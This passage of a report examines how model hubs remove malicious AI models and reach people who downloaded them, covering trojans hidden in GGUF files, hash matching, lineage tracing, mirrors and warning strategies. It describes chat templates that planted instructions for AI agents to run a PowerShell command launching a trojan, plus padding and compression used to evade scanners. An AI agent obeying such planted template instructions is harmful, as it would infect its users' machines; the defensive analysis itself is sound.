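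The policy's wording is part of the difficulty, because almost any good programming model can "generate malicious code" if someone gets it to comply. Applying the phrase literally would mean removing much of what the hub hosts, so staff have to judge what a model is for, and its name and description may be the only evidence. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". GitHub also considers purpose. A staff member, replying to a question about a policy on sexual images and disinformation, wrote that GitHub would generally allow uncensored models for research but not projects directed at malicious ends.

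Judging purpose this way will always produce some inconsistent decisions, but that doesn't explain why the hub treated two models differently when they came from the same uploader and had nearly the same description. A short public reason for each removal would help other developers understand the rule and let outsiders check whether the hub was applying it fairly.

These complaints are fairly weak evidence of how Hugging Face treats malware that attacks its own users. In those cases nobody seriously argues that the model should stay up, and the hub has usually acted quickly once someone reported it. The evidence of inconsistency there is more limited; for example, test-lora-weights stayed available after the hub had marked it as unsafe. Staff may not have looked at it, given how many models carry warnings.

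### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and let it use the hub to hurt rivals.

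In its announcement, Nvidia promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that Nvidia engineers can help improve its safety, but it doesn't mention takedowns or warnings to users. More money could pay for faster scanning and more reviewers. Nvidia also has its own reasons to want the hub to be safe, since it has published more than 500 models there.

The purchase would also make the hub's wide discretion more controversial. Nvidia would own the company that decides whether to disable a rival's model, and the current terms allow removal without a stated reason. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to abuse this power, but a competitor whose model was removed after a false alarm would have reason to be suspicious. Having an email address to write to, with no deadline for a decision, would do little to reassure it.

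## Copies that survive the takedown

After a hub disables a malicious model, copies can remain on other hubs, on mirrors, in derivative models and in the caches of people who ran it. Most of these problems occurred in the Mir2k and timdedid campaigns of November 2026, which researchers and reporters followed almost day by day.

### Two campaigns in November 2026

On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. A scanner can detect extra data at the end of a GGUF file without downloading the whole file, because the start of the file lists the position and size of every block of weights, and the scanner can compare this list with the file's length. Düzgün also examined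 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

The five malicious models that the scan found had 2,428 downloads between them.

| Model | What the attacker hid in it | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | A Windows trojan after the weights, followed by filler | 1,488 |
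| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | The same trojan, compressed | 458 |
| timdedid/qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored, timdedid/qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED and timdedid/qwen3-cyber-UNCENSORED-2 | An instruction to AI agents in the chat template | 482 in total |

Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header points to, so the trojan after the weights didn't affect how Mir2k's models ran. The safetensors format would have prevented this trick, because its loader rejects files with leftover bytes. Half a megabyte of filler hid the first trojan from scanners that check only the last few kilobytes. Compression hid the second trojan by removing the patterns that identify a Windows program.

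Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates. The account replaced both templates on 26 November, and again about nine hours later. The new templates contained the hidden message, in French, that made the model print the command for starting the trojan. The command was for PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

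Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the trojan without the template that activates it. This copy is much less dangerous because loading the model doesn't start the trojan. But the trojan is still on the disk, and the same command from any other source could start it. Some software also checks for a newer revision each time it runs, and could have automatically replaced the file with the version that activates the trojan. The published reports don't separate the 1,946 Mir2k downloads into those before and after the change.

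The timdedid account uploaded the same file three times under different names on 21 and 22 November. One name included "qwen3.8", but the file was a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. The instruction in its template could work only if the model followed it and was running as an agent with permission to use PowerShell.

By 28 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Faisal reports 2,807 total downloads as of that day, 379 more than Düzgün had counted the day before. Some of the extra downloads may have come from researchers who had read Düzgün's post and wanted samples.

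The number of people affected could exceed the download count, although Düzgün and Faisal both treat the count as an upper limit. One download can supply many machines in a company, and the count leaves out other hubs. The number of actual infections is unknown and could well be far lower than the count, because each attack needed someone to run a command or an agent to run one for them.

KIberblick identified the copy still on Ollama, timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, without downloading it. KIberblick requested only the manifest, a short list of the model's parts and their hashes, and found the malicious file's hash there. This is a quick and safe way to check another hub if someone knows which model to look at.

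### How much to take down

When an owner makes a harmful change to a good model, the usual remedy is to go back to the last revision before the change. With Mir2k's models, that would have restored a clean template but left the trojan in the file. A warning that named only the revisions of 26 November would have misled earlier downloaders into thinking they were safe. Investigators need to examine a malicious repository from its first revision, even if the visible attack began later.

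They also need to check the account's other repositories and look for the same file elsewhere. The timdedid file appeared under four names on two hubs, but all four copies had the same hash, so searching each hub for that hash would have found them all. An outsider who knew only the name "qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored" would not have known to look for "qwen3-1.7b-cyber".

A hub's blocklist should contain only the hashes of files that someone has found to be harmful. A malicious repository usually also contains ordinary files, such as a tokenizer copied from the real model. If the hub blocked those hashes too, it could block the genuine model and thousands of its legitimate derivatives.

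### What hash matching misses

If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, they can be treated as identical. But changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so the lack of a match is very weak evidence that one file wasn't copied from the other.

| What someone does to a malicious GGUF file | Does the file's hash still match? | Which parts stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Renames it or uploads it to another hub | Yes | All of them |
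| Edits the chat template | No | The weights and any program after them |
| Adds or removes bytes at the end | No | The weights and the template |
| Compresses the weights further | No | Usually the template |
| Fine-tunes the model or merges it with another | No | Possibly the template |

A GGUF file includes its chat template, so each time Mir2k changed a template, the file's hash changed too. Mir2k replaced each model's original template twice, so the two models had at least six file hashes between them, all for files containing the same trojan. A company that searched its machines for only the latest two hashes would have missed every copy from before 26 November.

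One solution is to match the harmful part instead of the whole file. ThreatRoundup lists the hash of the trojan itself, which is the same whichever file the trojan came from. To use this hash on a model file, a scanner first has to extract the trojan, and for one of the models also decompress it. Düzgün published four detection rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns that identify malware. Such rules can still recognise a file after small edits, as long as the pattern remains.

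Which part of a file to match depends on where the attacker made the malicious change. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a Mir2k file without the trojan and leave the weights unchanged, so a search for the weights would also flag the cleaned copies, and probably the harmless model that Mir2k started from. If the backdoor is in the weights, they are the right part to search for, and the search would find copies in which someone had changed only the template or the description. The llama.cpp project includes a program, gguf-hash, that computes a separate hash for each block of weights.

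Further compression defeats even that search, because it changes the numbers in nearly every block. When compressing a Mir2k model, a conversion tool that reads only the listed parts of the file should drop the trojan and keep the template. The model's output would then still direct users to run a command that unpacks the trojan, even though the new file no longer contains it. The command could still do harm on a machine that also held the original file.

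### Tracing derivatives

To find derivatives with changed weights, investigators usually start with what uploaders have declared about which model they based theirs on and how they made it. They search for models whose uploaders named the malicious model as the parent, then repeat the search for each model they find.

Many of these links are missing. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face. At least 36% had no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model, and others had a card with no useful information about the model's origin. That left about 330,000 informative cards. From a random sample of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the model's actual parent, which is at most about 165,000 models, or one in five of those examined.

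Many of the other cards named only the original model at the top of the family tree. Suppose someone fine-tunes a genuine model, A, into a backdoored model, B, and a volunteer compresses B into C. If C's card names only A, a search for B's children won't find C. The investigator could search for all of A's descendants instead, but a popular model may have thousands, and most won't derive from B.

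Those figures are from 2024. A more recent snapshot of Hugging Face, from July 2025, contains about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links, according to *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026). That is an average of 1.6 links per model, but many models could still have no recorded parent, because a merged model can have several. Laufer and colleagues, who built family trees from such records, found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatic text. The pages of distant descendants may therefore be the least informative.

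*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. It trained classifiers to fill the gaps from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The method works because people change these settings in predictable ways. For example, a derivative often loses general text-generation settings, and a compressed one gains quantization settings.

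Ajibode and colleagues could trace 31,795 chains of steps, such as fine-tuning followed by compression, from the declared data alone, and 131,788 after using classifiers to fill the gaps. Knowing the steps helps an investigator judge whether a backdoor is likely to have survived them. However, the classifiers predict how someone made a model, not which model they started from, so they can't find an undeclared child of a malicious model. They also need a configuration file, which a repository that offers only a GGUF file may not have.

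If the declarations are missing, investigators have to compare the models themselves. Using the weight comparison described earlier, Bin Adil and Aamir easily recognised a compressed copy of Mistral-7B. Reconstructing a whole family of models is harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which model came from which, but it assumes that each derivative has exactly one parent and that no model in the family is missing. Merged models break the first assumption because they have more than one parent, and a takedown can break the second because outside researchers can no longer download the malicious model.

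Images from related models also tend to have similar fingerprints. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) gave 13 public image models and 5 merged ones the same 400 captions, then compared the fingerprints of the resulting images with the models' known family tree. Across the 153 pairs of models, the correlation between fingerprint similarity and family closeness was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order. That is strong enough to suggest which models to examine first, but far too weak to justify telling a developer that their model descends from a malicious one.

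The hub is in the best position to find derivatives of a disabled model. It keeps the model's files and can compare them with later uploads, whereas outsiders may have only the samples that someone saved. Before disabling a repository, the hub's staff should save the list of models that name it as their parent. They can then test those models, contact their makers, and compare the disabled model's weights with those of the most popular remaining relatives. This wouldn't find every derivative, but it would cover those that most people are likely to be running.

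### What a program does with its cached copy

A program that has already cached a model usually keeps working after the hub disables the model, and gives its owner no sign that anything has changed. This is because of how huggingface_hub, the Python library that Transformers uses for downloads, handles errors.

When a program requests the newest revision of a model, the library first checks the hub for the current version of each file. In the source code of release 1.0, from October 2025, the library treats most refusals from the hub like a lost connection. If the hub responds that it has disabled the repository or can't find it, the library returns the cached file, if there is one, and drops the error. Programs therefore receive the message "Access to this resource is disabled" only if they have no cached copy, in which case the takedown has already protected them.

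This design is reasonable because a server that already has all the files it needs shouldn't stop when a hub goes offline for an hour or a company's access token expires. But the library doesn't distinguish a temporary fault from a deliberate takedown.

A user who has specified a commit hash gets even less warning. If the files for that revision are in the cache, the library loads them without contacting the hub, so a program can keep loading a malicious revision for years.

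Removing a single file can be more noticeable to existing users than disabling the whole repository. If the repository is still online and the hub reports that the newest revision has no such file, the library passes on the error even if an old copy is in the cache, and the engineer responsible has to find out what happened. A hub shouldn't choose to remove only the file for this reason, though, because that leaves the old revision available to everyone else.

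The library already has a separate error for disabled repositories, so it could solve part of this problem by handling them differently. Refusing to load the cached copy would protect people from malware, but it would also break products that rely on a harmless model if a hub disabled it over its licence. Loading the model with a prominent warning would keep those products running, but it would also leave a malicious model running until someone read the warning. The best choice depends on the reason for the takedown, which the current error message doesn't give.

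Later releases may behave differently. An engineer can test one by caching a harmless model from their own account, making its repository private and restarting the program without a login. This test won't help with programs that open a GGUF file directly from a folder, because they never check the file with the hub.

### Models that people upload again

People sometimes deliberately restore models that a hub has removed. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

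Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so about one in ten had reappeared on one other site within a couple of months. A batch-upload program made reuploading them easy. The new pages had names like "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for the imitated person's name would not have found them. Users found a model by entering its old name, old address or SHA-256 hash on a separate website.

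404 Media found the copies the same way. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data from Civitai before the deletions. The reporter took details from their list of deleted models, which included the hashes, and entered them into the archive's search page. Hugging Face could have found the exact copies directly by checking those hashes against its stored files.

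Hash matching would be a good way to find these copies because the archivists wanted to preserve the originals. But an attacker who uploads malware again can change a few bytes to give the file a new hash. The attacker behind the mining campaign of autumn 2026 returned within days with 19 more repositories, and a list of old hashes might not have caught them.

Malicious models probably return less often than the Civitai case suggests, because hundreds of people wanted the banned models and hardly anyone wants a trojan. Still, some users might re-upload a malicious model without knowing what it is. All five GGUF models of November 2026 were advertised as "uncensored", and people who collect such models have reason to expect hubs to remove them. If a popular one disappears without explanation, a collector may assume that the hub objected to its content and upload a saved copy to help others.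 A public notice that the file contains malware would make that much less likely.

### Mirrors that keep deleted files

A mirror is a server that copies a public collection, often to speed up downloads in another country. Mirrors of software packages show how long a deleted file can last when nobody is trying to preserve it. Guo, Xu and colleagues looked for 2,035 malicious Python packages on 14 mirrors of PyPI in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023).

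| Mirror | Malicious packages found, of 2,035 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 82% |
| BFSU | 1,638 | 80% |
| Tencent | 1,362 | 67% |
| Kakao | 224 | 11% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 | 0.2% |

Mirrors copy new packages from PyPI at regular intervals, but some mirroring software, including the common program Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. A malicious package that was on PyPI for a few hours can therefore stay on a mirror for years. Mirrors differ in this respect, which is encouraging because it suggests that the problem comes from how each operator sets up its server.

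The highest shares probably overstate the problem. When PyPI had already removed a package, Guo and colleagues looked for its files on mirrors, including those of Tsinghua and Tencent, so packages that had disappeared everywhere were less likely to be in the sample. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) started from a longer list of 23,730 malicious packages in ten software ecosystems. Its researchers searched 23 mirrors and other sources but obtained the files for only 9,141, or 39%, which suggests that many deleted packages become hard to find.

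Guo and colleagues also write that over 72% of malicious packages remained "for an extended period" after discovery. This figure comes from the download records of 861 packages, not from a count of copies left on mirrors. For 622 of them, the time between discovery and the last download was longer than the time between release and discovery, so people or automatic programs were often still downloading a package long after someone had exposed it. Two packages had downloads about 1,500 days after discovery, and 31% of the packages had more than 100 downloads after discovery. Some of those downloads were probably by researchers collecting samples, as Guo and colleagues were.

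Nobody has published a similar count for AI models. The closest equivalent inside a company is an internal registry, a private collection of models that staff have copied from public hubs. Deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove it from such a registry unless someone has set the registry up to do so, and new machines may keep installing the model from there. KIberblick therefore advised companies to search both their internal registries and their employees' computers for the November models.

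Mirror operators could fix most of this by copying deletions as well as additions. But investigators often rely on mirrors for samples after the original is gone, as both package studies did. Mirrors can instead block public downloads of a deleted file and keep one copy for researchers who ask for it.

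## Reaching people who already downloaded the model

Once a hub has disabled a malicious repository, the people most at risk are those who already downloaded it, and the hub may not know who they are. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 is a useful case for examining how to help them, because it had a very large number of downloads, its payload stole passwords, and a security company published a warning on the day it found the malware.

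### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared on Hugging Face. The AI security company HiddenLayer analysed it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's PDF, but added an instruction to clone the repository (copy all of it to one's computer) and then run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac.

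The Python script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public site for sharing snippets of data. On Windows, that command led in several steps to an infostealer, which collects saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sends them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. The Hacker News points out that because the command was hosted on an outside site, the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository.

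In under 18 hours, the repository received 667 likes and roughly 244,000 downloads, which took it to the top of the trending list. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts that liked it had names made up of a first name, a last name and three digits, while 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated both the likes and the downloads.

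The names are strong evidence that the likes were fake, but weaker evidence that the downloads were. According to heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the attackers probably generated some of the downloads automatically to push the repository up the ranking. One ordinary computer could have managed all 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, which is fewer than four a second.

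Some of the suspicious accounts also followed anthfu, the account with the six related repositories. It had uploaded them on 24 April with a nearly identical script, which fetched its command from the same address. They had been available for 13 days when HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter. Their names referred to other models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so someone who had downloaded one could easily have ignored a headline about a fake OpenAI model.

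A Reddit user had also identified the malware, warned a forum for people who run models at home, and reported it to Hugging Face and Microsoft, according to the news site TokenFeed. HiddenLayer found the code on 7 May, reported it to Hugging Face's security team and published its advisory while the repository was still online. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms and disabled it. HiddenLayer noted the removal in an update early the next morning.

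HiddenLayer also changed its advice between the two versions. It first told affected Windows users to disconnect the machine from sensitive networks, change their passwords and keys, and run a full antivirus scan. The later version recommended wiping the machine and not logging in to anything from it until that was done. Someone who read only the first version might have typed new passwords into an infected computer. A first warning should therefore tell readers to come back for updates and should give only steps that are safe even if the infection is worse than expected.

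### Whether Hugging Face warned anyone

Rescana's *Supply Chain Attack*, a blog post from a company that assesses suppliers' security, lists a "Hugging Face Security Advisory" among its references but gives no date or description for it. No public copy of such an advisory has been found. HiddenLayer, The Hacker News and heise report the takedown, but none of them mentions a notice from Hugging Face. Hugging Face most likely published no notice for people who had already downloaded the model. It may have emailed some of them, but no recipient seems to have said so publicly.

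Hugging Face does warn users when someone breaks into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which let programs log in on their behalf, and to review recent account activity. It also gave an email address for anyone who thought they were affected. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data, and promised to contact affected parties directly "as required".

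In 2024, Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting demos. It revoked some tokens and emailed their owners, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

| Incident | Public notice from Hugging Face | Direct messages from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected access to Spaces secrets, 2024 | Yes | Emails to users whose tokens it revoked |
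| Intrusion of July 2026 | Yes, within days | Promised to affected parties |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter, May 2026 | None known | None known |

The difference is partly because, after a break-in, the company can work out whose tokens the intruder might have seen, and it is responsible for the failure. The victims of the fake Privacy Filter may have had no account, and nobody had broken into the hub.

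But the most useful part of the July notice didn't depend on knowing who was affected. Hugging Face asked all its users to replace their tokens, although most had probably lost nothing. It could have published a similar paragraph in May without any download records. It also had its own reason to do so, because a program that steals browser passwords and cookies may well steal Hugging Face logins too.

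Notices from the hub also reach more people than those from a little-known researcher. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* repeated the July advice for users in Thailand. A commenter on the original post asked whether there was a feed for future security notices. A feed that also covered malicious models would take little work to add and would especially help companies, which could monitor it automatically.

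### What a hub knows about downloaders

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, as it stood in October 2024, explains that the hub measures a model's downloads by counting every request for certain files, usually `config.json`. This includes HEAD requests, which programs send to check whether their cached copy is up to date without fetching the file. A server that restarts every night could therefore add 30 downloads a month for a model it fetched once. For GGUF models, every GGUF file counts, so a user who clones a repository with eight compressed versions adds eight downloads.

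Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* says that the hub counts everything fetched from one IP address within five minutes as a single dataset download. The page describes no such rule for models. Package registries' download counts also don't show how many people have downloaded a package. npm's *numeric precision matters* says its counts include downloads by build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis.

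Press reports sometimes treat download counts as counts of computers. In *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić turned the download count into more than 240,000 computers, which the count doesn't support.

To warn people directly, the hub needs records of individual downloads. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* gives some idea of what it can log. Organisations on its most expensive plan can buy a record of every request for their own models. Each entry gives the time, the repository, the country and region, the program that made the request, and a scrambled form of the user's account ID or, for someone who hasn't logged in, their internet address. Customers aren't meant to be able to reverse the scrambling. Hugging Face must see the real ID or address before scrambling it, but it might not keep such records for every repository, because it has to set up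 the export specially for each customer.

| Downloader | What the hub can know | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Internet address, rough location, program and time | An estimate of how far the model spread, or a notice passed on by the internet provider |
| Logged in | The account as well, and through it an email address | An email, or a warning the next time the person logs in |
| Approved for a gated model | Username and email address, and answers to any extra questions | An email to everyone who was given access |

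The exported records don't include the revision, so if a repository's contents changed, the hub would have to infer the revision from the time of the request. For instance, it could identify who had fetched a Mir2k model before the chat template changed.

Gated models provide the best contact details for people who downloaded them, but the attacker may be the one who holds those details. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must agree to share their username and email address with the model's authors to get access. An author who is an attacker therefore has a mailing list of likely victims, and can send them a fake security warning before the hub sends a real one. The list is more useful when someone has hijacked an honest developer's repository, because the developer can then write to people who already know the name. Access goes to individuals rather than whole organisations,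 so a warning may still go to an employee who has since left.

Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page that shows an organisation's administrators how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so. The page doesn't record which repositories the data came from, so a company can't use it to identify who downloaded a malicious model. An administrator who knows the date of an attack could rule out members whose last download was before it, but would have to ask the rest.

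### Ways to deliver a warning

A notice on the disabled page takes almost no work and needs no records, but it reaches only people who return to that page. In the Open-OSS case, the victims had been looking for OpenAI's model, and some of them probably went looking for it again when the fake didn't work. A warning on the real model's page might have reached more of them than a notice on the fake page, though the hub would have needed OpenAI's help or a way to add such warnings itself.

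Email reaches people who have no reason to return to the site. It takes little work apart from answering replies, and Hugging Face has shown that it can send such warnings. The main gap is that email can't reach people who downloaded the model anonymously. A company's automated systems may also share one account whose inbox nobody reads. An email telling people that they have downloaded malware and must change their passwords also looks like phishing. Cookies stolen by the infostealer can let an attacker into a victim's mailbox without a password, and the attacker might then delete the warning. Repeating the message inside the user's Hugging Face account and leaving login links out of the email would help with some of these problems.

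A warning in the download software could reach anonymous users without anyone keeping a list of them. The next time a program requested the disabled model, the hub would reply that it was malicious, and the library would show this to the user instead of silently loading the cached copy. This would suit victims of the mining campaign of autumn 2026, who loaded the models through Transformers on servers that might restart many times. It would have done nothing for victims of the fake Privacy Filter, who ran a script by hand. It also can't reach a machine that is offline, uses an old version of the library or specifies a cached commit hash. The drawbacks are mostly the development work and the disruption if a false alarm stopped a working product.

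Anyone can read a public advisory such as HiddenLayer's, but few hub users follow security news. Advisories probably help most when they reach a company's security staff, because one person can search the whole company's network records for the attacker's addresses and find affected employees who never heard of the case. HiddenLayer published the addresses, file hashes and scheduled task names needed for this work. Package registries can do part of the matching automatically by comparing an advisory with the list of packages a project uses.

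Antivirus companies don't need to know who downloaded the model either, because they can send a signature, a description of the malicious file, to every machine that runs their product. The potential reach is very large on Windows, which comes with Microsoft Defender. The Open-OSS attacker had prepared for this. The malware set Defender to ignore the file that contained the infostealer, tried to switch off two other Windows monitoring features, and later removed the Defender setting and one of its own scripts. A scan a week later might find no infostealer, even though the passwords had already been stolen.

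The cloned folder containing `loader.py` would probably still be there. The user could learn what had happened from a signature for that script, if it covered both known versions, which have different hashes but contact the same address. Signatures are much less useful for backdoors.

Internet providers can find infected machines because they can see which customers contact an attacker's server. This works well for a miner or a reverse shell, which keeps connecting. The Open-OSS infostealer was built to run once and didn't survive a restart, so a provider would have needed records from the day of the infection. The provider also has to match an IP address to a customer and write to them, at its own expense, about an incident that isn't its own. At a company or university, thousands of people may share that IP address.

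National cyber-security teams can pass a list of addresses to the providers in their country. This extra step delays the warning, but the teams have contacts that a hub lacks. They are most useful when the victims are public bodies or companies they already work with.

### How many people act on a notice

Researchers have tested security notices in controlled experiments, though with owners of websites, servers and home devices instead of people who download models. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore reported malware to the owners and hosting companies of some infected websites and sent no reports for a control group. After 16 days, 62% of the sites whose owners got a detailed report were clean, compared with 45% of the control group. Reports with little detail worked about as well as no report.

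Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, wrote to operators whose servers still had the Heartbleed flaw in their encryption software, starting with one randomly chosen group. Before they contacted the second group, 39.5% of the first had begun to fix the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second. Li and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, compared several ways of sending such messages. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contact worked better than the alternatives, including messages sent through national computer emergency response teams. Even then, most recipients did nothing, and reminders didn't help.

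The fourth experiment probably comes closest to the situation of someone running a model at home. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin and colleagues (2019) worked with an internet provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and routers. Emails made no measurable difference compared with sending nothing. When the provider instead restricted the customer's connection and showed an explanation, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days.

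Restarting a device usually removes Mirai, and between 58% and 74% of infections among customers who got no notice disappeared anyway. Restarting doesn't undo the theft of passwords, so fewer people would recover from an infostealer without a warning, and a warning can make more difference.

These results suggest that warnings work better when they interrupt what a person is doing. A library that refuses to load a malicious model until the user has read an explanation is more like the restricted connection than the email. The results also suggest that an email should name the repository and the date, and explain how the recipient can check whether they ran the script. "A model you downloaded may be unsafe" is the sort of vague report that failed in the website experiment.

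### From 244,000 downloads to people warned

The estimate below shows how a large count can shrink. Only the first figure comes from the case. The rates are all assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change, and the emails are hypothetical.

| Step | Assumed rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads counted by the hub | None | 244,000 |
| Downloads that the attacker didn't generate | 5% | 12,200 |
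| Of those, downloads by people and not by scanners or mirrors | 50% | 6,100 |
| Separate people | Two counted downloads each | 3,050 |
| People who ran the script on Windows | 20% | 610 |
| Of the 610, people who had logged in to download | 30% | 183 |
| Of the 183, people who read an email from the hub | 50% | About 92 |
| Of the 610, people who see a public advisory in time | 10% | 61 |

If seeing the advisory and reading the email are independent, about 143 of the 610 victims (23%) get at least one warning. Only the advisory is known to have been issued, and it alone would reach 61. Not everyone who reads a warning acts on it. If the effect were as large as in the website experiment, where a detailed report raised the share of cleaned sites by 17 percentage points, about 24 of the 143 would secure their accounts because of the warning. Some of the others would have done so anyway.

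The share of fake downloads is the weakest assumption in the table. If the attacker generated half of the downloads, there were 6,100 victims; if the attacker generated 99.9%, there were about 12. This matters a great deal for judging how serious the attack was, but it doesn't change the proportion of victims who get a warning. That proportion would rise if more of the victims had logged in. If 80% had logged in instead of 30%, the email and the advisory together would reach about 281 of the 610 victims.

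The hub wouldn't know who had run the script, so it would have to email all 915 logged-in downloaders. Four out of five of them wouldn't be infected. The email should take those people little time to read, which is another reason to begin by asking whether they ran `start.bat` or `loader.py` on Windows.

The estimate also doesn't account for how long the warning takes to arrive. An infostealer sends what it finds to the attacker within minutes, who may use it the same day. A warning that arrives after a week can still protect an account the attacker hasn't used yet, but the 143 people in the example wouldn't benefit equally.

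### The case against keeping download records

To email downloaders, a hub has to keep a record of who downloaded what, and there are good reasons not to keep one. A list of the models a company has tried reveals some of its plans. A person may not want anyone to know that they downloaded an uncensored model, or one that answers questions about a particular illness. Police and lawyers can demand these records, and thieves can steal them. The intruder in July 2026 reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it would also own any records of who has downloaded its competitors' models.

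Supporters of keeping records can answer that the hub already handles much of this information. It sells scrambled request records to some publishers, and for 90 days it keeps figures on how much data each user downloads. This only partly answers the objection, because total data per person reveals far less than a list of repositories, and a company that briefly sees an internet address doesn't have to record it.

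A better reply is that the records needn't be kept for long. Investigators found the fake Privacy Filter within about a day of its rise, the fake Qwen2 model after three days, the first Mir2k model after four and the anthfu repositories after 13. A list of accounts, repositories and dates, without internet addresses and deleted after 30 days, would have been enough to send warning emails in all of these cases. A weight backdoor might go unnoticed for a year, though, and it's hard to justify keeping everyone's history that long for an attack that nobody has yet documented on a hub.

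Hubs could also let users opt in to safety notices about a model. Someone who opted in would have no reason to object to the hub keeping a record of the download. But few people will sign up for warnings about a danger they haven't thought of, and those who do would probably have read the advisory anyway.

Checking for malicious files on the user's own machine solves part of the problem. The hub can publish a list of hashes of known malicious files, and the download library can periodically fetch the whole list and compare it with the local cache. The hub then doesn't learn who has which file, and anonymous users get the same warning as everyone else. This would miss derivatives, edited copies and files outside the cache, including folders that people cloned by hand, as the Open-OSS victims did. Email is still the only direct way to reach those people.

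The Python Software Foundation's *Privacy Notice* describes a public dataset of PyPI downloads that contains no personal information. Researchers can use this kind of data to see how widely a bad package spread and whether people are still downloading it, but nobody can use it to contact the people who downloaded the package.

A hub could reasonably start with the local check for everyone and a 30-day record for logged-in users, which they could switch off. It shouldn't make people log in just so that it can warn them later. That would let it reach more victims, but only by recording the habits of millions of people who never download anything malicious. Users should also be able to find out how long a hub keeps such data. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's privacy policy gives no retention period for IP addresses or device data, so people who downloaded a model last month can't tell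 from it whether the hub still has any record of them.

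## How PyPI and npm remove malicious packages

A package registry is a public website from which programmers download software libraries, called packages. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. A programmer types a command with a package's name, and an installer (such as pip or uv for Python) downloads the newest version and any other packages it needs. As on a model hub, anyone with an account can upload. Both registries have dealt with malicious uploads for years, and PyPI publishes detailed accounts of how it handles them.

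On PyPI, each package has a project, which contains numbered releases. A release consists of one or more files, for example one for each operating system, and is roughly equivalent to a revision on a model hub.

### From a report to a quarantine

PyPI used to ask people to report malware by email. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* describes the replacement, a "Report project as malware" button on every project's page. Only logged-in users can see it, which helps staff prevent abuse. The form asks for a reason and a link to the malicious file or lines of code. Researchers can also apply to become trusted reporters, called "observers", who can send reports automatically from their own software.

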